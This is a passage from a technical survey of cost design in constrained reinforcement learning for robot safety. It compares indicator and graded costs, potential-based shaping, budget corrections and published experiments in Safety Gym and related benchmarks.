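The shaped cost is c⁺ = c + p, where c is the original cost and p is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The designer needs a way to tell safe states from unsafe ones and a record of what the robot did, but no formula for distance. Because p is never negative, a policy that keeps the total of c⁺ within the limit also keeps the total of c within it. Adding p is meant as a safety factor against errors in the algorithm, and it also smooths out a sparse cost.

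This cost changes during training because Achiam and colleagues update the model in every round, and because the chance of entering the oil depends on what the robot usually does next. A position half a metre from the oil may have a high p while the robot still drives straight ahead and a low p after it has learned to turn. If the model misses a danger, the 0-or-1 part of the cost still applies once the robot is in the oil.

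Predicted distances can also replace measured ones. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that navigates with a single camera. A learned model predicts a probability distribution over the clearance that a planned sequence of movements will leave. The collision risk is the probability that the sequence breaks a clearance condition. A designer can tighten this condition to make the robot react to obstacles from further away. The program estimates the probability from fixed points in the distribution because random samples would make the estimate vary.

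### The same routes under each form

The table gives the total cost of five routes. The robot moves at 0.25 m per step unless the row is marked "fast", and starts 2 m from the centre of the oil except in the last row. The margin is 0.25 m, the hinge applies to speeds above 0.25 m per step, and the approach charge treats distances inside the oil as negative. The smooth field uses Tan and colleagues' settings. The table has no column for a learned probability because it depends on the robot's policy.

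| What the robot does | Indicator | Depth | Indicator with margin | Speed hinge | Approach | Smooth field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round, touching the edge | 0 | 0 | about 10 | 0 | 1.0 | about 9 |
| Crosses the centre slowly | 8 | 4.0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | about 13 |
| Crosses the centre fast | 4 | 2.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | about 7 |
| Clips the edge slowly | 5 | 0.64 | 7 | 0 | 1.2 | about 8 |
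| Comes from 3 m away, passes 0.5 m from the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | about 1.5 |

With the margin, following the edge incurs the same cost as driving slowly through the middle. The robot can avoid the cost entirely by swinging slightly wider, on a route of about 4.8 m instead of 4.5 m. The smooth field assigns some cost to every position, so no route avoids it entirely.

The approach cost is the same at any speed, so the robot can no longer reduce it by crossing faster. But it depends heavily on where the robot starts. A robot that comes from 3 m away and passes the oil at a safe distance receives a cost of 2.5, while one that starts 1 m from the edge and drives straight through the centre receives only 2.0.

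Only the speed hinge gives the fast crossing a higher cost than the slow one. It doesn't depend on the oil, so a designer who cares about skidding would have to combine it with one of the others, for instance by penalizing excess speed only inside the oil.

### What a budget of 1 buys

With a budget of 1 per episode, the robot can clip the edge in one episode out of five under an indicator cost. Under the depth cost, it can clip the edge in every episode and still have 0.36 of the budget left. Under the smooth field, it would exceed the budget even if it passed half a metre away every time.

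The cost also depends on the unit. If the program measures depth in centimetres, the edge-clip has a cost of 64, and a budget of 1 practically forbids it. Converting the budget to 100 permits the same behaviour as before, but the agent still learns differently. If the robot's mean cost is 4.0 m and λ rises by 0.035 times the excess over the budget, λ rises by 0.105 in metres and by 10.5 in centimetres. Each step's cost is also 100 times larger, so the penalty grows 10,000 times faster unless the program rescales it.

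The total also depends on the length of a time step. A robot that moves at the same speed but records its depth twice as often doubles its total. An indicator's total doubles too, but the designer can still divide it by the number of steps to get a percentage.

A graded cost loses this simple reading as a probability. For the depth cost:

average cost per step = Pr(in the oil) × average depth while in it

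If the cost is the robot's depth inside a hazard, an average of 0.01 m could mean that it spends 1% of its steps at the centre, 1 m deep, 10% at a depth of 10 cm, or all of them at a depth of 1 cm. Roy and colleagues restricted their method to indicators because of this ambiguity.

An average depth still limits how often the robot can be deep in the hazard. If the average is 0.01 m, the robot can be half a metre deep or more on at most 2% of its steps, because a larger share would push the average above 0.01 m. And if a graded cost is at least 1 everywhere in the hazard, its average can't be lower than the probability of being there, so a budget on the average also caps that probability. Achiam and colleagues' cost has this property because it only adds to an indicator. The depth cost doesn't, because it is close to zero just inside the edge.

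When indicators are added together, the average cost can also stop being a probability. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that is too close to three others has a cost of 3 for that step, so its average cost is the expected number of close neighbours, which can be greater than 1.

Tan and colleagues show that it can be hard to choose a limit for the total of a graded cost. They gave their smooth cost to an existing method called CGPO, which limits the sum over a flight. With a limit of 5, the drone reached its goal in only 10.3% of trials. With a limit of 40, it reached the goal in 97.7% but hit an obstacle in 92.75%. A limit between the two might have worked better, but it is hard to choose one because very different flights can have the same total. In a 300-step training flight, a total of 40 could come from staying half a metre from an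 obstacle throughout, or from spending about 25 steps at the centre of one.

The paper's own method limits an approximation of the largest cost in a flight, which is easier to interpret. Its threshold of 0.35 corresponds to a clearance of about 0.26 m. For the comparison with an uncapped formula, the threshold was that formula's value at the same clearance. This is a sensible way to convert the limit, but it works only because both limits apply to something close to the worst moment. The limit did not guarantee this clearance. In tests, the drone averaged 0.57 on this measure, and in 5% of trials it came within 2 cm of an obstacle or hit it.

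### Benchmarks that mix both kinds

Current benchmarks use indicators and graded costs side by side. CRAX has five types of constraint:

| Constraint | Cost at each step |
|---|---|
| Hazard | 0 or 1 for touching a solid obstacle; graded by depth in a hazard the robot can enter |
| Speed | 0 or 1 by default, with a hinge as an option |
| Height | Hinge above a maximum height |
| Contact | 0 or 1 for each forbidden foot that touches the ground |
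| Boundary | 0 or 1 for leaving the permitted area |

These are the basic forms, and each task applies its own weights. A task can include both kinds. At the hardest level of the *Goal* task, the cost of a round hazard depends on how far into it the robot is, while the cost of a square hazard is the same at its corner as at its centre. The program adds these costs to those for hitting solid obstacles. If all the weights are 1, one step in contact with an obstacle adds as much cost as four steps a quarter of the way into a round hazard.

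Tomilin and colleagues use a cost budget of 25 for every task. At the easiest level, ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, stayed within it on only two of the eight tasks. Both had graded costs: one penalized a humanoid robot for rising above a height limit, and the other penalized a walking robot by the squared depth of its feet in hazards. The budget therefore did not restrict PPO on those tasks, though SAC, which also ignores costs, exceeded it on the height task. Staying within the budget on these two tasks is weak evidence that an algorithm can obey a constraint. The graded costs may not be the only reason PPO stayed within it, since the tasks differ in many other ways.

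A designer can instead set different budgets for different forms of cost. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, measures violations in three ways. The "event" cost is 1 if any violation occurs at a step. The "fraction" cost is the share of monitored parts that break the rule, such as finger joints outside their permitted range. The "excess" cost is how far a quantity goes beyond its limit, on a normalized scale. The budget is 5% of the number of steps for event and fraction costs and 2% for excess costs, so a 720-step piece has budgets of 36 and 14.4.

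If the cost is an event, the 36 means that violations may occur on 5% of steps. The 14.4 doesn't correspond to a fixed share of steps, because the hands could exceed the limit by 0.02 at every step or by 0.2 at one step in ten. Xu and colleagues also compare costs only within a task and do not average them across tasks with different scales.

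## When does a graded cost change what is permitted?

A designer may replace an indicator with a graded cost for two reasons. The agent may be learning slowly because the indicator is zero until the robot is already in the oil, so the designer wants a more informative signal for the same rule. Or the designer may want a different rule, because the current one treats the centre of the oil like the edge.

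A designer who replaces one cost with another can easily change what is permitted without meaning to. The designer can find out what the new cost permits by comparing its total with the old cost's total over the same episodes, with the budget unchanged.

### Costs that only go up

A designer tightens the constraint by making the new cost c′ at least as large as the old cost c at every step. Then C′(π) ≥ C(π) for every policy π, so any policy that satisfies C′(π) ≤ d also satisfies C(π) ≤ d.

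Achiam and colleagues rely on this when they add a predicted probability of danger to their 0-or-1 cost. They trained with and without the added term and measured the original cost both times. The term offset almost all of their algorithm's overshoot, which was small to begin with.

However, tightening also rules out policies that the original constraint allowed, including harmless ones. With a budget of 4 and a plain indicator, the robot can follow the edge of the oil in every episode and incur zero cost. With a margin of 0.25 m, the same route has a cost of about 10, which exceeds the budget even though the robot never enters the oil. If the added cost is positive everywhere, as in a smooth risk field, there may be no feasible policy. Raising the budget allows excluded policies again but weakens the guarantee, since a budget of 10 on c′ only ensures that the original cost stays below 10.

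### Costs that sometimes go down

If c′ is lower than c in some states, the agent can commit its violations there. For example, depth in an oil patch of radius 1 m is never more than 1 metre, so the depth cost never exceeds the indicator. At any given budget, the depth cost therefore permits everything the indicator permits and more. With a budget of 1, the robot can clip the edge in every episode under the depth cost, but in only one in five under the indicator.

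With distance measured in centimetres, the same formula is stricter in most places but looser near the edge. A single step at the centre incurs a cost of 100, but a robot that skims the oil half a centimetre from the edge incurs 0.5 per step, so a budget of 1 allows it two steps there instead of one.

If c′ is always at least k times the original cost c, for some positive k, then a budget of k × d on c′ keeps c within d. Adding the indicator to the depth cost meets this condition with k = 1.

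Negative costs can loosen the constraint much further. The signed distance R − x, where x is the distance from the centre, is positive in the oil and negative outside it. Suppose the robot starts 2 m from the centre and drives slowly through it to the goal on the other side. Its positions in the oil add 4.0 to the total and those outside subtract 5.0, which leaves −1.0, so the robot satisfies a budget of zero despite spending eight steps in the oil. A signed-distance cost failed in experiments by He and colleagues.

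### Charging for a change in potential

A third kind of added term varies during the episode but cancels out by the end. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced it for rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the motivation to a failure in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress towards its goal and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. The added term prevents this by taking the bonus back when the agent gives up its progress.

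The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds the change in potential to the cost at every step. Φ should be high near danger, so that the robot incurs a positive cost for getting closer and a negative cost for moving away.

Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the potential after each step. Over three steps, the shaped total is:

c₁ + (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + c₂ + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + c₃ + (Φ₃ − Φ₂)

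= (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + (Φ₁ − Φ₁) + (Φ₂ − Φ₂) + Φ₃ − Φ₀

= (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. However long the episode, the result is:

shaped total = original total + last potential − first potential

For the oil, let Φ be 5 minus the distance from the centre in metres, or zero beyond 5 m, and set it to zero when the episode ends. The robot starts 2 m from the centre, where Φ is 3, and drives straight through at 0.5 m per step:

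| Step | Distance from centre (m) | Indicator cost | Change in potential | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 to 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 to 2, goal | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Total | | 4 | −3 | 1 |

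The first potential is 3 and the last is 0, so the shaped total is the original total minus 3. A budget of 1 on the shaped cost therefore allows an original cost of 4. This robot can cross the oil at full speed in every episode and stay within budget.

This shift doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, because it moves every policy's total by the same amount. But a cost budget is fixed, so shifting the cost totals without shifting the budget changes which policies meet it.

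To correct for this, the designer subtracts the first potential from the budget, which here gives 1 − 3 = −2. If episodes start in different places, the designer subtracts the average first potential. This average is the same for every policy, which follows from an identity that Achiam and colleagues prove in their appendix.

A designer can also keep the original budget, adjust λ using the original cost, and train only the cost critic on the shaped cost. This works because the potential lowers the expected cost of every action in a state by the same amount, so the cost advantages don't change.

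He and colleagues penalize a robot for moving toward a hazard but give it no credit for moving away. With that credit, the penalty would be a potential term, and its total would equal the robot's starting distance from the hazard minus its final distance, regardless of its path. Counting only the approaches turns a learning aid into a new rule against approaching.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added term of this kind may change the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows something about which states can follow which. Both results concern the best policy under a reward, so neither removes the need to correct the budget.

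### Where the episode stops

After the shaping terms cancel, the potential of the last state remains in the total, and that state depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The first is better, but after shaping the agent prefers the second for any discount factor above about 0.1.

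The same thing happens with costs when a time limit cuts episodes off. Suppose two robots start at a potential of 3 and never enter the oil. When time runs out, one is just outside the oil, where Φ is 4, and the other is more than 5 m away, where Φ is 0. Their shaped totals are 1 and −3. The corrected budget is −2, so the first robot exceeds it even though it never entered the oil.

A constant correction to the budget cannot fix this. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, but the same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it. He had earlier suggested cancelling the shaping term on the final step alone, but that only moves the problem to the previous state. If the program pauses an episode to update the policy and uses the critic to estimate the remaining cost, the potential should stay as it is, because the estimate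 of a critic trained on the shaped cost already includes the later shaping terms.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the last potential is set to zero in a task with a reward only at the goal, every attempt that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. The paper keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning and accepts that the best policy may change. Similarly, if the last potential of a shaped cost is zero, a near miss has the same total cost as a wide detour. This is correct if the designer wants to keep the original constraint. If near misses ought to count, the designer has to change the constraint instead of using a potential.

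### Discounting and refunds

When the constraint discounts future costs, the added term has to be γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). One step adds the potential of the next state with a total weight of γᵗ⁺¹, and the following step subtracts it with the same weight. Grześ works through the sum for an episode of N steps:

discounted shaped total = discounted original total + γᴺ × last potential − first potential

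The first potential has full weight, so the budget correction is the same as before. The last potential has less weight in longer episodes. At γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.92 after 8 steps and nearly zero after 1,000.

The cancellation fails if the shaping term and the constraint use different discount factors. Suppose the program computes the term with γ = 0.99 but adds up costs without discounting, as Safety Gym's usual cost limit of 25 requires. A robot that waits just outside the oil, where Φ is 4, then has a shaping cost of 0.99 × 4 − 4 = −0.04 at every step. After 100 steps these costs add up to −4, enough to offset the cost of a fast crossing. In the reverse case, where the term has no γ but the constraint is discounted, lingering near the oil raises the total cost, because the negative shaping cost for leaving comes later and is discounted more.

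Refunds also break the usual rule that costs cannot be negative, and a corrected budget of −2 breaks the requirement in *SHAPO* (2026) that the budget be positive. In the table above, the running total reaches 5 after six steps and then falls to 1, so stopping the episode once the total passed the budget would be a mistake. Replacing negative costs with zero would keep the total at 5 and accidentally tighten the constraint. A critic whose output cannot go below zero could not represent the refunds.

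### Moving cost around within an episode

Potential shaping is close to the more general idea of redistributing an episode's cost over its steps while keeping the episode's total the same. Doing this for every episode leaves each policy's average total cost unchanged, so the same policies meet the budget and the best of them is the same. The Lagrangian R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) is also unchanged for every policy and every λ.

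*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) proves that two costs with the same total over every episode permit the same policies in a CMDP, and calls such costs return-equivalent. The paper uses this result to justify spreading a single cost at the end of a recorded episode over the steps that led up to it. The proof requires only that the totals be equal, so it holds even if the program assigns the cost to the wrong steps.

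The totals must match in each episode, not just on average over the training data. Suppose half of the recorded episodes take a route that costs 2 and half take a route that costs 0. Changing both costs to 1 keeps the average the same. But a policy that always takes the first route would now average 1 instead of 2, so a budget of 1 would permit it.

The totals must also use the same discounting as the constraint. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every violation has a cost of 1 at step 100, which gives a discounted cost of 0.37. Spreading the same cost evenly over the steps up to that point raises the discounted cost to 0.63, and moving it all to the first step raises it to 1. A discounted budget of 0.1 would then permit a violation in 27%, 16% and 10% of episodes respectively, although the undiscounted total per violation is 1 in all three cases.

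Discounting can give even a safe episode a positive cost. If a near miss adds 0.5 at step 10 and the program subtracts 0.5 at step 60, the undiscounted total is zero but the discounted total is about 0.18.

Gelo and colleagues' own paper has this gap. They define the constraint with a discounted total, and their learning rule discounts future values, but they prove equivalence only for plain sums, so the theorem doesn't cover the constraint as they define it. Moving positive costs earlier tends to tighten a discounted constraint, so the error is probably on the safe side. To preserve the discounted total exactly, a program that moves a cost k steps earlier has to multiply it by γᵏ, but then the plain totals no longer match.

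Equivalent costs can still differ in how well the cost critic learns from them, and the only reason to shape a cost without changing the constraint is to help the critic learn.

### A potential from an automaton

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried this early on in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They wrote each constraint as a pattern of forbidden events and used a finite automaton to detect it. An automaton is a small set of states with rules for moving between them as each new symbol arrives. To forbid "left, right, left, right", for instance, the automaton's state records how much of the pattern the agent has completed, and reaching the last state marks a violation.

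The automaton's state also indicates how close the agent is to a violation, and Quint and colleagues based their potential on it:

Φ(q) = (1/2) to the power (expected steps from q to a violation / baseline)

Here q is the automaton's state. The program estimates the expected number of steps to a violation from recent episodes. The baseline is the episode length divided by the budget, so an episode of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25 has a baseline of 40 steps. The potential Φ is then 1 at a violation, 0.5 when the agent is on average 40 steps away from one, and 0.03 at 200 steps. The shaped cost is the ordinary cost plus β × (γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)), where β scales the shaping.

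The estimates change as the policy improves, but the program updates them only between episodes, so the potentials still cancel within each episode. Because Φ never exceeds 1, the budget correction is at most β, which is small compared with the budget of 25 if β is 1. A mismatch in discounting could matter more. With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and an average potential of 0.5, the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps would fall by about 5.

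For Safety Gym, the automaton read the strongest signal from the robot's hazard sensors, rounded to one of ten levels. A violation was contact with a hazard, which is the benchmark's own definition. Quint and colleagues trained two robots on six tasks each, using PPO-Lagrangian with a cost budget of 25. They counted violations with Safety Gym's original cost, so shaping could not artificially improve the results.

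Their main comparison, however, is not about shaping. It tests the effect of showing the agent the automaton's state as an extra input. These are some of the results, as percentages of what ordinary PPO scored without a constraint:

| Task | Return, without and with the extra input | Violations at the end of training, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 92%, 75% | 93%, 43% |
| Point-Goal2 | 2%, 20% | 6%, 8% |
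| Point-Push2 | 67%, 94% | 30%, 17% |
| Car-Push2 | 3%, 26% | 12%, 9% |

The extra input lowered the cost rate over all of training in 11 of the 12 tasks. Quint and colleagues report that it was at least as good on both return and cost in six tasks. This matches the published figures if cost means the rate over training, but the count falls to four if cost means violations at the end of training.

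The evidence for the shaped cost itself is weaker. In Safety Gym experiments with a range of penalty weights, shaping brought a higher return for the same cost only at small weights, where both return and cost were high. It helped least when the penalty was strong enough to make the agent careful.

They also tested shaping on Atari games, with eight combinations of game and constraint. The setting with the fewest violations used the shaped cost in three of the eight combinations, and the setting with the highest reward also used it in three. If shaping made no difference, about half of the best settings would include it by chance. One of the three combinations where shaping had the fewest violations involved dodging bullets in *Space Invaders*, where the ordinary agent already had none.

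One likely reason for the small effect in Safety Gym is that a trained cost critic already penalises moves towards a hazard, as a rise in potential would. A potential helps most when the critic's estimates are poor, but contact with hazards in Safety Gym is frequent enough for a critic to learn from.

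## What happens in experiments when graded costs are used?

Experiments with graded costs go back at least to 2017, when Achiam and colleagues added a learned estimate of danger to a 0-or-1 cost. They wanted to correct small errors in their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Later researchers aimed to use graded costs to train agents that never break the rule.

### A safety factor for an approximate algorithm

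CPO restricts how far the policy can change in one update. Within that range, it picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the cost limit. If no such change exists, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. The predictions are approximate, so the policy can still slightly exceed the limit.

To guard against this, Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of danger to the cost, looking 5 steps ahead for a simple point-shaped robot and 20 for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. When they compared CPO with and without this term, it removed nearly all of an already small excess.

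The ablation doesn't include a run with the plain cost and a slightly lower limit. Lowering the limit might have removed the same excess, so the experiment doesn't show that the prediction itself helped.

The added term also needed tuning. In one task, the four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, with a limit of 0.2 on the cost of bombs per episode. The researchers multiplied the predicted probability by 0.01 in this task. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that the full probability would make the limit much stricter. If the network predicts a bomb with certainty on each of the 20 steps before it, that bomb adds about 21 to the cost instead of 1. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.2 would then allow one bomb in about 100 episodes instead of one in five. With the smaller weight, a predicted bomb adds only about 1.2.

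### Why algorithms miss a limit of zero

He et al. tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. Both algorithms brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but with a harder limit of zero, both still had violations after training had levelled off.

Costs can't be negative, so limiting the average cost to zero essentially bans violations. Both algorithms tend to keep the average close to the limit, sometimes above it and sometimes below, but the average can't fall below a limit of zero.

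Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that Lagrangian methods have another problem when the cost limit is zero. The multiplier falls only when the average cost is below the limit, and the cost can't be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall. The agent may stay unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts too low, and may stay overcautious if it rises too high.

To reduce violations, He and colleagues tried setting the cost limit below zero. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost a lot of reward. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO used its updates to reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

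That second result is a little surprising because, under the plain update rule, a limit of −1 raises the multiplier in every round, even if the robot does nothing wrong. Yet He et al. say the penalty stays about the same. One possible reason is that many implementations rescale the update, so a larger excess does not raise the multiplier much faster.

### Charging for approach

He and colleagues next replaced the cost with their charge for approach, and also tried its signed and 0-or-1 versions. All three failed, in different ways:

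| Cost used in training | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for approach | Zero violations, poor reward | Nearly zero violations, good reward |
| Signed change in distance | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| 0-or-1 charge for approach | Zero violations, very poor reward | Nearly zero violations, very poor reward |

The signed version fails because it gives credit for moving away from hazards. A robot that ends up further from the nearest hazard than it started satisfies a cost limit of zero, even if it drove through a hazard on the way.

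With the plain approach cost, a robot can meet a limit of zero by standing still, but rarely while travelling to a goal among hazards. CPO prioritizes the constraint over reward, which is consistent with its reaching zero violations quickly but earning poor reward. PPO-Lagrangian trades cost off against reward, so it can allow some harmless approaches. With the 0-or-1 version of the cost, even standing still does not meet the limit.

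The same cost produced a usable robot with one algorithm and a nearly useless one with the other. A designer can't judge from a graded cost's formula alone whether it will work with a given algorithm.

### A cost found by evolution

Since none of the hand-written costs was good enough, He and colleagues used an evolutionary search to tune the 41-parameter network whose output they add to the ordinary cost. To score each candidate, they trained one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian and averaged the two agents' violations, so a cost that suited only one algorithm would score badly. Once more than a tenth of the candidates had reached zero violations, the search kept those with the highest reward.

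None of the first 50 candidates reached zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took 54 hours with 25 candidates training at a time, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary run.

The search used a single task, in which a point-shaped robot drives to a goal among circular hazards. Because the search selected for zero violations on that task, results on other tasks are better evidence. He and colleagues tested three variations, in which they replaced the hazards with pillars, had the robot push a box, or made both changes. Both algorithms quickly reached zero violations on all of these tasks with the evolved cost and a limit of zero, but neither did with the ordinary cost.

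The evolved cost also worked for a wheeled robot, again with both algorithms. With Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations but CPO did not. CPO failed to learn the task, earning no meaningful reward with or without the evolved cost. The paper's abstract overlooks this case when it reports zero violations in all environments.

Both algorithms earned less reward in exchange for greater safety. He and colleagues describe the reward as comparable to the baselines' but acknowledge a drop, which they show only in learning curves and not as a percentage.

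A much simpler cost, with a triple margin around the hazard, also reached zero violations with both algorithms. The evolved cost earned far more reward, probably because the search had selected for reward. But the comparison is uneven, since the reported training times imply that the search covered hundreds of candidates, while the researchers tried only a few margins. A finer search over margins might have closed some of the gap.

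### What the evolved cost does and doesn't prove

The results from He and colleagues support the claim that extra cost near a hazard can make these two algorithms stop entering it. This is narrower than their conclusion that a proper cost function is the key to zero violations.

The evolved network uses a sigmoid function to keep its output from going negative. A sigmoid is always above zero, so every position adds at least a little extra cost, and no policy can bring the combined cost down to the limit of zero. The learning curves are consistent with this, since true violations fell to zero while the combined cost stayed above zero.

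The agents therefore never solved the constrained problem, since it had no feasible policy. They stopped entering hazards because training kept pushing down a cost that was highest beside the hazards. With a Lagrangian method, the pressure to reduce the cost can keep growing throughout training, so the final balance between safety and reward may depend on when training stops.

The evolved cost also combined two changes, giving the agent information before it reached a hazard and penalising positions that the original constraint allowed. A potential term with a corrected budget would have supplied the information without the stricter rule, but the experiments didn't test one. The success of the triple margin suggests that much of the evolved cost's effect came from the stricter rule.

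Observing no violations does not prove that violations are impossible. Each training round contained 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes of the usual length. If 30 episodes pass without a violation, the true rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. A curve that stays at zero for 100 rounds is much stronger evidence, because 3,000 episodes without a violation lower that upper limit to 0.1%.

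### Was the baseline really an indicator?

He and colleagues present their work as an alternative to indicator costs, which they call too sparse. But their appendix lists a cost of 0 or 1 only for pillars, while for hazards it lists the depth formula. Safety Gym by default turns any positive cost into 1, so it is unclear from the paper whether the agents ever received the depth itself.

If the agents did train on depth, the hazard experiments compared two graded costs, one with an extra term, rather than an indicator with a graded cost. The baseline's failure would then be evidence against grading the cost by depth inside a hazard, at least as a way to reach zero.

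The main result holds either way. Except when the robot exactly touches the edge, total depth is zero only if the robot never enters the hazard, so a limit of zero forbids the same thing under both costs. The pillar tasks show the same pattern, and according to the appendix, their baseline cost was an indicator.

The evolved cost and the margin both penalize the agent outside the hazard, whereas the depth and indicator costs penalize it only inside. The useful distinction in these experiments is whether the penalty starts before or after the agent enters the hazard. This has little to do with whether the cost is graded, since the margin can penalize early with a plain 0-or-1 cost.

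The ambiguity causes more trouble when the limit is above zero, because two papers can report costs on the same benchmark in different units. For the oil patch, an average indicator cost of 0.5 means half an unsafe step per episode. With an average depth cost of 0.5, the robot could clip the edge in 78% of episodes and average nearly four unsafe steps per episode. Readers can often tell which cost a study used from its single-episode totals, since indicator totals are whole numbers and depth totals rarely are.

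The tasks also differ. He et al. used one type of obstacle at a time. Wagner et al. used the hardest versions of the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, where the *Goal* and *Push* tasks each combine two types of obstacle. We therefore can't tell which method is better by comparing the zero in one paper with the average cost of 18 in the other.

### Keeping the cost and changing the algorithm

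Wagner and colleagues also want zero violations, but they keep the benchmark's cost unchanged and alter how the agent learns from it. They argue that when any violation is a catastrophe, using a positive limit confuses a statement of what is safe with a setting that helps training. To make progress, agents needed from well below 1 violation per episode on speed and circle tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks.

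Wagner and colleagues trace CPO's poor reward when the cost limit is zero to its recovery steps. Suppose the goal is in a room with oil on the floor. Early in training, a robot that enters the room sometimes drives into the oil. A recovery step reduces this risk partly by making the robot less likely to enter the room. The robot then gets fewer chances to learn that it could steer round the oil. They prove that this happens in a small example with two decisions, where CPO can never raise the probability of entering the state that leads to the reward.

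Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, first estimates the largest reduction in cost that one update could achieve. It then requires only a fraction β of that reduction, usually 0.75, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. The program calculates one step that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, then mixes them:

share of the cost step = (a + βb) / (a + b)

Here a is the predicted rise in cost from the reward step and b is the predicted fall from the cost step. If a is 2 and b is 4, the update must reduce the cost by 3, so the cost step's share is (2 + 3) / (2 + 4) = 5/6 and the reward step's is 1/6. At β = 1 the whole update would be the cost step, as in CPO's recovery. If the reward step already lowers the cost enough, the program uses only that step.

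Wagner and colleagues prove that, for a finite problem with exact calculations, this approach reaches the lowest possible cost and, for β below 1, the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version uses estimates from samples, so the proof doesn't cover it.

They compared it with ten other algorithms on seven tasks, all with a limit of zero where the algorithm uses one. Each run lasted 20 million steps, with five runs per task. They measured the share of episodes without any violation and the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. These are some of the results:

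| Algorithm | *Car Circle* | *Point Goal* | *Car Goal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% safe, reward 7.5 | 68% safe, reward 1.6 | 66% safe, reward 1.4 |
| CPO | 99% safe, reward 0.96 | 86% safe, reward −1.3 | 82% safe, reward −0.73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% safe, reward 11 | 79% safe, reward 0.09 | 75% safe, reward 0.23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% safe, reward 7.5 | 47% safe, reward 1.3 | 45% safe, reward 1.2 |

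On *Car Circle*, where a wheeled robot earns reward for circling within a boundary, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times as much reward. This is good evidence that CPO's caution there came from the algorithm, not the cost.

The results on the *Goal* tasks are less encouraging. CPO was safer than SB-TRPO but had a negative reward, which means its robots tended to move away from the goal. SB-TRPO made some progress toward the goal, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. Its average cost on *Point Goal* was 18, so the episodes with a violation had an average cost of about 56, which is too high for a brief violation. No algorithm in the study avoided violations in more than 89% of episodes on either *Goal* task.

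Limited training may explain some of this shortfall. On a related button-pressing task, SB-TRPO was still improving after Wagner and colleagues extended training by 125%.

### Does a looser limit help?

Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the other algorithms with a limit of 15. They conclude that on the easier tasks this made the agents much less safe without substantially improving the reward. This is clearly true on *Swimmer Velocity*, a speed-limit task, where CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%.

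The other results of loosening the limit are more mixed. On *Car Circle*, CPO's safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%, but its safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. On *Point Goal*, a Lagrangian method called RCPO went from a safe reward of about zero to 1.0, while its safe episodes fell from 85% to 71%. The new algorithm, SB-TRPO, achieved a similar 1.6 and 68% on that task, so loosening the limit, though a crude way to restore reward, recovered much of the same benefit.

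SB-TRPO also has a setting to tune, β. Its main results come from a version that learns from recorded totals without a critic. In a version with critics, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of safe *Point Goal* episodes from 51% to 69% but cut the safe reward from 5.0 to 1.7. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as not overly sensitive to β.

Wagner and colleagues partly blame sparse costs for the violations that remain. In the navigation tasks, a hazard costs 1 only when the robot touches it, so most updates contain little information about near misses. On *Car Circle*, the cost sometimes rose again after policies had brought it almost to zero, because the update has no measure of how close the robot is to the boundary. A margin or a distance-based cost would provide that measure. The paper makes the strongest case for changing the algorithm,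 but its results also support changing the cost. In the meantime, Wagner and colleagues recommend separate safeguards when the robot is in use.

### Other changes to the algorithm

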